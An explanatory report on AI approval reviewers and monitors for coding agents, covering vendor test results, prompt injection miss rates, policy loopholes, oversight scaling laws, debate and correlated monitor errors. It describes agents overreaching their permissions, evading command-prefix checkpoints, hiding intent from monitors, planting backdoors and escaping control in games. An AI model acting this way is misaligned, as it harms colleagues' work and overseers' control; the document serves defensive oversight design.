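OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the company tested Auto-review mostly on synthetic ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of a set of prompt injection cases, but that figure covers only running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed the extra cases mostly because it rated them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still more relevant to a team worried about deleted branches, because the higher one leaves out deletions.

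In a third test, on the hard part of a set called MonitoringBench, the reviewer succeeded on 96.1% of sequences. It succeeded if it would have rejected at least one action in the sequence, which is easier than catching a particular action.

Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and reported that it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic deliberately made that trade for every customer, including those who would have accepted more interruptions for fewer misses.

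Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later ran synthetic attacks against the reviewer. Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested the new version on others that Anthropic had not seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

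Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but auto mode's reviewer had little to stop, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. OpenAI's Auto-review made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

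All these results are for particular versions. OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* reported that OpenAI revised a review check for its coding agents in October, after two internal tasks that nothing had stopped automatically. That check may not have been Auto-review. By late November, Anthropic had moved its reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, and customers can now choose a different model for it. Anyone who approved the reviewer based on a test should know which version the test covered.

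### What the vendors do not promise

OpenAI states that Auto-review is not a guarantee of security. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. OpenAI recommends other monitors for that risk, including chain-of-thought monitors. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate identities for agents, and tools for observing what they do.

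Anthropic says that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it. Its advice to have people review high-stakes changes is reasonable, but the customer has to decide which changes are high-stakes and make sure that a person sees them, because the product will not always identify them.

### Actions that always go to a person

Both products keep a few decisions for people. Codex asks the user for access when its agent wants to operate another application on their computer. Claude Code does the same for tools whose makers have marked them as needing a person. When it runs in a terminal, it also asks the user about commands that would delete something like their entire home folder, and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately. Treating silence as a refusal is a good rule for any action that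 requires a person's approval.

Customers can add their own checkpoints, such as a rule that requires a person's approval whenever the agent sends changes to the shared server with the command "git push". But the rule matches only commands that begin with those words, and Anthropic warns that the agent can write the same command another way, for example by naming a folder first. The push would then go ahead without a person's approval, and the team would still believe it had a checkpoint. A team can discover this most simply by having an agent push in several different ways on a test server. For a more thorough check, Anthropic suggests inspecting the full text of each command.

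Other products set different limits on what an AI may approve. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, explain that Amazon's coding tool Kiro has a reviewer that approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user when it isn't sure. This can handle the close calls that Kozlovski described, provided the reviewer recognises them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a project and where Claude may approve changes. If several rules apply, the strictest prevails. One advantage of such a file is that colleagues can read it and argue about it before anything goes wrong.

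The branches example suggests two reasons to require a person's approval. Other people would bear the loss, and the reviewer may never receive the fact that would show the command is harmful. When both are true, a better reviewer won't help much. The team should either send such deletions to a person who can check with the colleagues or remove the agent's permission to make them.

### Whether the user can override the reviewer

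An AI reviewer needs to know what the user wants. Anthropic tested one that received only commands and found it useless. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from reading too much permission into something the user had said.

Anthropic handles this by ranking its rules:

- Some refusals are absolute. By default these cover data exfiltration, such as sending a company's code or secrets somewhere external. To do it anyway, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.
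- Other refusals give way to a written exception, or to a user who has asked for that exact action.

A user would authorise the agent to force-push (overwrite a branch's shared history) by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo". Permission covers one action unless the user clearly grants it for longer. Auto-review also approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asks for them.

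Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do. The user had wanted the report shared, so a reviewer that considered only that general goal might have approved the publication.

Users can also restrict the agent in conversation, for instance by typing "don't push". The reviewer then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, it finds the restriction by rereading the transcript each time. In a long session, Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses earlier conversation, and the restriction is then lost, a weakness that a written rule does not have.

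None of this settles whether the user was entitled to give permission. If the programmer had typed "delete every branch on the server older than a month", that explicit request could have lifted the refusal, and the colleagues would still have lost their work. A company that wants the team's policy to override one member's request has to make the refusal absolute or remove the permission.

### Who writes the policy

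The developer writes the first version of the policy. OpenAI publishes its default policy, and Anthropic lets customers print theirs. Administrators and individual users can then adapt it. In Codex, the company's policy takes precedence over the user's, while Claude Code combines their rules. A programmer using Claude Code can't delete the company's rules, but can add an exception that overrides one of its ordinary refusals. Anthropic says the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". The only rules the company's programmers can't override are absolute refusals and those that block a command before it reaches the reviewer.

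A security manager could easily mistake an ordinary refusal for one that binds everyone. They can check by having someone with a normal account add an exception and try the command. Claude Code does ignore reviewer policies stored in the project's own folder, which could otherwise let a project downloaded from a stranger bring permissions with it.

Customised policies can also fail because of what they leave out. If an administrator writes a new list of absolute refusals and omits the marker that keeps the built-in ones, the rule against data exfiltration disappears, and the reviewer can approve exfiltration it was meant always to refuse. The agent's daily behaviour may not reveal the change. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, and an assessor should read that output rather than the company's policy document.

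Customers who keep the built-in rules also receive the vendor's later changes to them. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the blocked actions included pushing directly to a project's main branch. By late November 2026, the default rules allowed the agent to push to any branch of the project it was working in, including the main one, except those whose names mark them for deployment. The reviewer still checks what the push contains and blocks force-pushes. The new rule may well suit most teams, but a team that relied on the old one now has a different policy, possibly without anyone there having discussed it.

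### Who has decided when the default changes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for one type of subscription. Developers had to enable it, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set something else. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, whose sessions still started with manual approval.

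Anthropic had evidence for the change, including a study in which auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. In its review of flagged sessions, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Even so, the new default is probably safer for people who approve everything without reading it. But it also applies to people who check every action carefully, for whom Anthropic itself had called auto mode "arguably a regression".

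Other vendors have left the choice to the customer. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user reviews requests unless someone selects Auto-review. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer could approve proposed changes to a project's code, but that this feature is off until an administrator authorises it. An assessor then at least knows whom to ask, though the administrator may understand little about the reviewer.

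A vendor that switches the default has made the decision and is responsible for explaining its reasons and tests. Anthropic has published much of that explanation, but it can't know that a particular team keeps unfinished work on a shared server. The team knows this but may not know how the reviewer interprets vague instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described the same split in knowledge between programmers and commanders, and it leaves nobody who satisfies the tracing condition.

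An administrator who receives clear notice of a change, has the authority to refuse it and does nothing can fairly be said to have accepted it. Anthropic promised to email the administrators of its Enterprise customers before the switch, and they can set a different default or turn auto mode off. It is much less convincing to say the same of a programmer who sees a single notice at the top of a terminal window on a busy morning. That programmer may not know that the company had a choice, and can't accept a risk on behalf of colleagues.

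A company can avoid the problem by giving one person authority over the setting and having them choose it explicitly, even if they choose the vendor's default. The setting then stays the same if the vendor later changes the default, and someone can explain why the team uses a reviewer and what it may approve. The same person should be responsible for the vendor's updates to the built-in rules, because an explicit setting doesn't stop those rules from changing. Individual subscribers have no administrator, so the notice matters more for them and should say what the reviewer misses.

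If nobody is responsible for the setting, people tend to discover the reviewer by accident. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reports that Auto-review accounted for more activity on a usage chart than the models the team had selected. Auto-review had been deciding requests for weeks when the customer asked what triggers it, what it does and whether anyone can turn it off. One reply suggests going back to manual approval or loosening the policies.

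## Measuring a monitor that is weaker than the system it watches

A team leader who has chosen an approval reviewer still has to judge whether it is good enough. The leader needs to know its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) and its false alarm rate on the kinds of action the team's agent takes, as well as how much of the agent's activity it reads. Suppose the reviewer reads 90% of the activity and misses 10% of the harmful actions there. If harmful actions are equally common in the activity it doesn't read, 19% of all harmful actions get through.

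*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the detection rate as the most important measure, because an agent's written reasoning can do well on every other measure while the monitor still misses what matters. The rate depends on how capable the monitor is, whether it colludes with the agent, and whether rationalisations in the agent's reasoning mislead it, which can happen without any attempt to deceive. The rate can also fall when the company replaces the agent with a stronger one, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

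### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight deteriorates as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters:

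chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. With no gap, the overseer wins half the time. It wins about 24% of games when the opponent is 200 points ahead and about 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A point on that scale is not the same as a point of skill in a game. They expected skill to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. Results from a simple counting game matched this pattern. In the four oversight games, the most important factor is which side's skill rises faster.

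| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify the one secretly working against them | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true answer after two models argue | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | Both, opponents more | 10.0% |
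| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers | 9.4% |

These figures are uncertain because the models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to reach a 400-point gap. A judge guessing at random would score 50% in debate, so debate's large lead over the other figures is less impressive than it looks.

Of the four games, Backdoor Code most resembles the work of a monitor that reads an agent's code. The opponent succeeded only if the program containing its hidden fault still passed its ordinary tests and gave a wrong output on an input the opponent chose, and the overseer missed the fault. Stronger models met the first two conditions more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. The overseer's success rate should therefore stop falling once every attempted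 backdoor works, so the 10% estimate may be too pessimistic. But real attacks may be harder to detect, because the backdoors in the game were often obvious to people and real ones can be spread across many files. The opponents in all four games were also ordinary models instructed to play a part.

According to the study, the same difference in general ability can matter a great deal in one task and very little in another, so a team leader can't infer a monitor's miss rate from its position on a general leaderboard.

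### When a chain of overseers helps

If the capability gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could use a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success to get the probability for the whole chain.

Suppose the agent is 800 points above the overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose the task also favours oversight, giving an overseer a 400-point advantage against a model of its own general level. Against the agent, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway up, both contests are even, and the chance of winning both is 25%. With three evenly spaced intermediate models, the overseer's side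 wins each contest 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. Adding more intermediate models lowers the chance of winning every contest.

Without that initial advantage, a longer chain makes oversight less likely to succeed. With a 400-point gap, the chance of success is 9% in one step but only 6% in two. Among the four games, longer chains worked best at wide gaps in those where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, a second step helped only over a middle range of gaps.

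The multiplication assumes that one link's failure doesn't affect the next, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on each other. With that assumption, even the best chain in this example fails two times in three. Approving a chain is also harder, because the approver needs evidence about every link, including those where no human could check the work directly.

### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

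Another approach is to give the weak overseer better material to work with. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Later researchers describe the results of early experiments as mixed. Short debates did not help in experiments from 2022. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, but had little or no effect when the judge saw everything.

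*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, the judge also heard from a critic, another instance of the strong model, which could agree or object. The study compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

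Debate helped in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It rose by 14.0 for a pair of Qwen models, but by only 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. In all three pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often. Accepting a wrong answer is the error that matters most in a monitor.

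Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In one pairing where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the argument instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team can test both conditions on its own commands before adding a critic. It may not need a full debate, since a single objection gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing.

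In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy on the specific question debated rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy did not improve when they heard from a single model arguing for one answer.

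AI judges without planted beliefs gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The people learned more from the debate, but they had much more room to improve. The title could give the wrong impression here, because several of the AI judges were still far more accurate than the people afterward.

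Carro and colleagues also let AI judges confer. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. A company that has three copies of a monitor discuss a command until they agree may therefore make a worse decision than if it had just counted their votes.

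Other formats may suit weaker judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges. Debate may also be useful in training. Carro and colleagues credit recent work with the first evidence that, compared with ordinary AI feedback, it reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its grader. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a debate procedure in which one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution and a judge decides. None of these experiments involved an approval reviewer, so they offer designs to test but can't be used to estimate such a reviewer's miss rate.

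### Why models miss the same things

A monitor can miss something because it is much less capable than the system it watches. It can also miss something because the two are similar, and choosing a stronger monitor can make this second problem worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Nobody has fully explained this, but models that learn from similar text by similar methods would plausibly acquire similar misconceptions.

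*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined how similarity between models affects AI judges. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so the paper's similarity measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. It also takes into account which wrong answers the models favoured and how strongly.

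Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study shows only a correlation, and it measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent's commands. But it suggests that using a different model from the agent is not enough to make a monitor independent.

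A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If they had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%. On every dataset, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result. Its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors persisted across model families and styles of instruction. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between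 three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose a company runs two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions, and either can block a command. Out of 1,000 harmful commands, the first monitor lets 100 through. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful commands pass both. But if the second monitor shares half of the first's misses, 50 commands, or 5%, pass both. The second monitor still misses only 10% of harmful commands overall, but it misses half of those the first lets through, which are the ones the company bought it to catch.

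Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases between these two:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a joint rate of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

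Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 open models judge whether statements were true. By one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint miss rate of the two monitors above from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each monitor's own miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that mixing families made little or no difference to how often two models accepted the same false statement. If a team can fund only one improvement, making the monitors more accurate will usually help more than mixing families.

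Averages are a poor guide to any particular pair, though, because the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The team therefore has to test its own pair by running both monitors on the same harmful commands and counting those that pass both. This takes more examples than people expect. If each monitor misses 20 commands out of 200, and ten of those are the same, the true share of one monitor's misses that the other also misses could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The team should count false alarms too, since two monitors that each wrongly block 2% of harmless commands could together block up to 4%.

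Contradictions can reveal some of the errors two models share, even when nobody has labelled the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. A team could try this with questions about whether a command affects other people's work. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the same false statement and consistently reject its opposite.

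### Monitors that go easy on their own work

The overlap is likely to be greatest when an agent checks itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and on actions such as sending email. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented the same action for assessment in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection.

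Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the layout of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably remove it.

Testing a monitor on other models' work can overstate how well it judges its own. Khullar and colleagues measured how often a monitor would rate a correct piece of code above an incorrect one, with 1 as a perfect score. In the follow-up format, a monitor scored 0.99 on code that another model had written, but only 0.89 to 0.92 when a model rated its own. Developers usually test monitors on a fixed collection of examples from elsewhere, so they would measure 0.99 and expect the same accuracy when the monitor reviews its own work. A simple remedy is to put the action in a new conversation and ask for a judgment there. A separate approval reviewer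 already works roughly this way, but an agent that finishes a task and is then asked whether its work is safe does not.

This bias differs from a general preference for one's own style, for which the evidence is less consistent. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but earlier work it cites found that one model favoured its own answers on programming and disfavoured them on medicine. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, showed no strong tendency for judges to favour their own model family. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor from the agent's family is lenient, or that one from another family is strict, without testing it on the work in question.

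### What the person who signs off can vouch for

Suppose the team collects 300 harmful commands from past incidents and the monitor catches them all. By a standard statistical rule, the true miss rate for similar commands is probably below 1%. But this result puts no limit on the miss rate for kinds of harm that nobody thought to collect, and neither would testing more commands of the same kinds.

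*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 cases and found large differences between them. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small monitor on examples of misbehaviour. It got better at catching the kinds it had trained on, but much of the improvement did not carry over to others, such as specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A team can run a modest version of this check by leaving out one kind of harm while it adjusts the monitor's instructions, then testing the monitor on that kind. If performance drops sharply, the monitor may also miss kinds of harm the team hasn't thought of. A good result is only mildly reassuring, because the team had already thought of the harm it tested. If the test cases include only honest mistakes, the check also doesn't show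 whether the monitor can catch deliberate evasion.

The person who signs off can therefore vouch only for a measured miss rate, on a described set of actions, for a particular agent and monitor in the format they use at work. If there are two monitors, the figure should be their joint miss rate from a trial, because multiplying the separate rates assumes an independence that these studies rarely found. The approval should lapse when the agent or a monitor changes. On the Elo scale that Engels and colleagues use, if an upgrade puts the agent 200 points ahead of a monitor it used to match, the monitor wins only about a quarter of the time.

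The signer has to rely on limits to the agent's permissions for anything the test didn't cover. The approval should also list what nobody tested, so that colleagues who keep unfinished work on the server can object before they lose it.

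## Checking that human reviewers catch what the monitor misses

A company that has measured its monitor's miss rate will often add a person to catch what it misses. The person might approve the agent's riskier commands, judge the monitor's alerts, or read a sample of what it let through. If the monitor misses one harmful command in ten and the person stops half of those, only one in twenty gets through. But the person can stop a missed command only if they see it and recognise it as harmful, and recent experiments suggest that people often do neither.

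### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the team leader approves the deletion of a colleague's branch because the monitor rated it harmless. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm went off. For example, the leader skims past the deletion in a transcript because the monitor didn't flag it.

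*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and attributed both largely to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and a programmer who approves commands while writing code is in that position. The review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, so a company can't expect much from telling its reviewers to be careful.

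Trials with doctors show how large the effect can be. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss on those cases was about twice the overall gap. The trial had no group without AI, though, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice on those cases rather than harm from the errors.

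In a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than at baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. An agent's command is often hard to check because it can depend on files that the person approving it has never opened.

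Experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to become suspicious. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

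People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that highly trained experts did this most. A person who can release blocked commands can therefore undo some of the monitor's correct decisions. The same report cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

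### The study with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

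The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
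| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column is the important one for a company that already has a monitor. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked 6 of them. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, although with only six blocked, the true share that people would block could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

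The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a monitor in place. They might well do worse, because they would expect the monitor to have dealt with anything serious.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some users face hundreds of prompts a day.

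The study has several limits. The testers had no work of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish a poor reviewer from a good one who made a single mistake, and the early and late figures come from different people. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for either side. Anthropic was also testing its own product. A company's own engineers, working on code they care about, would probably block more than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better than that to match auto mode, and the commands in the study were blatant.

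Serious unrequested harm was also rarer under auto mode (2.4% against 6.3%) in Anthropic's review of flagged sessions from real use, and the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. This is weaker evidence, because the percentages cover only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the auto mode figure would be lower even if the underlying risk were the same.

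### Whether people should review plans or rules instead

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This is partly because most prompts concern safe commands, but prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear (some reports involved both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can do almost anything.

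Plans are easier to judge than commands because they describe the work in ordinary language, and there are far fewer of them. This is a good reason to focus human review on plans. But the 39% doesn't show that people catch more danger in plans. Users may reject a plan because they would rather build the feature another way, and Anthropic's figure doesn't separate those rejections from ones made for safety reasons.

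The agent may also depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the deleted branches case, the programmer would have learned very little from a plan to "remove old branches". A plan that listed each branch and identified whether the copy was on the laptop or the server would have exposed the misunderstanding, provided the agent then kept to the list. A team that relies on people to approve plans therefore needs a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the approved plan.

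People could also write rules in advance instead of reviewing individual actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them and blocked 53.9%. The third group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%.

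Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, the rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already, though the study did not test that explanation.

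Yan's second group most closely resembles a company whose monitor sends alerts to a person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some participants may have wanted what they approved, since a traveller might be glad to have $12 travel insurance. On a shared server, however, the approver's own wishes are a poor guide to whether an action should go ahead, because other people bear the loss.

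### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

What people see makes a considerable difference to their decisions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that explain the system or how certain it is. The first kind did better in a series of experiments at Google DeepMind.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI model check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were more accurate by about 11 percentage points. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

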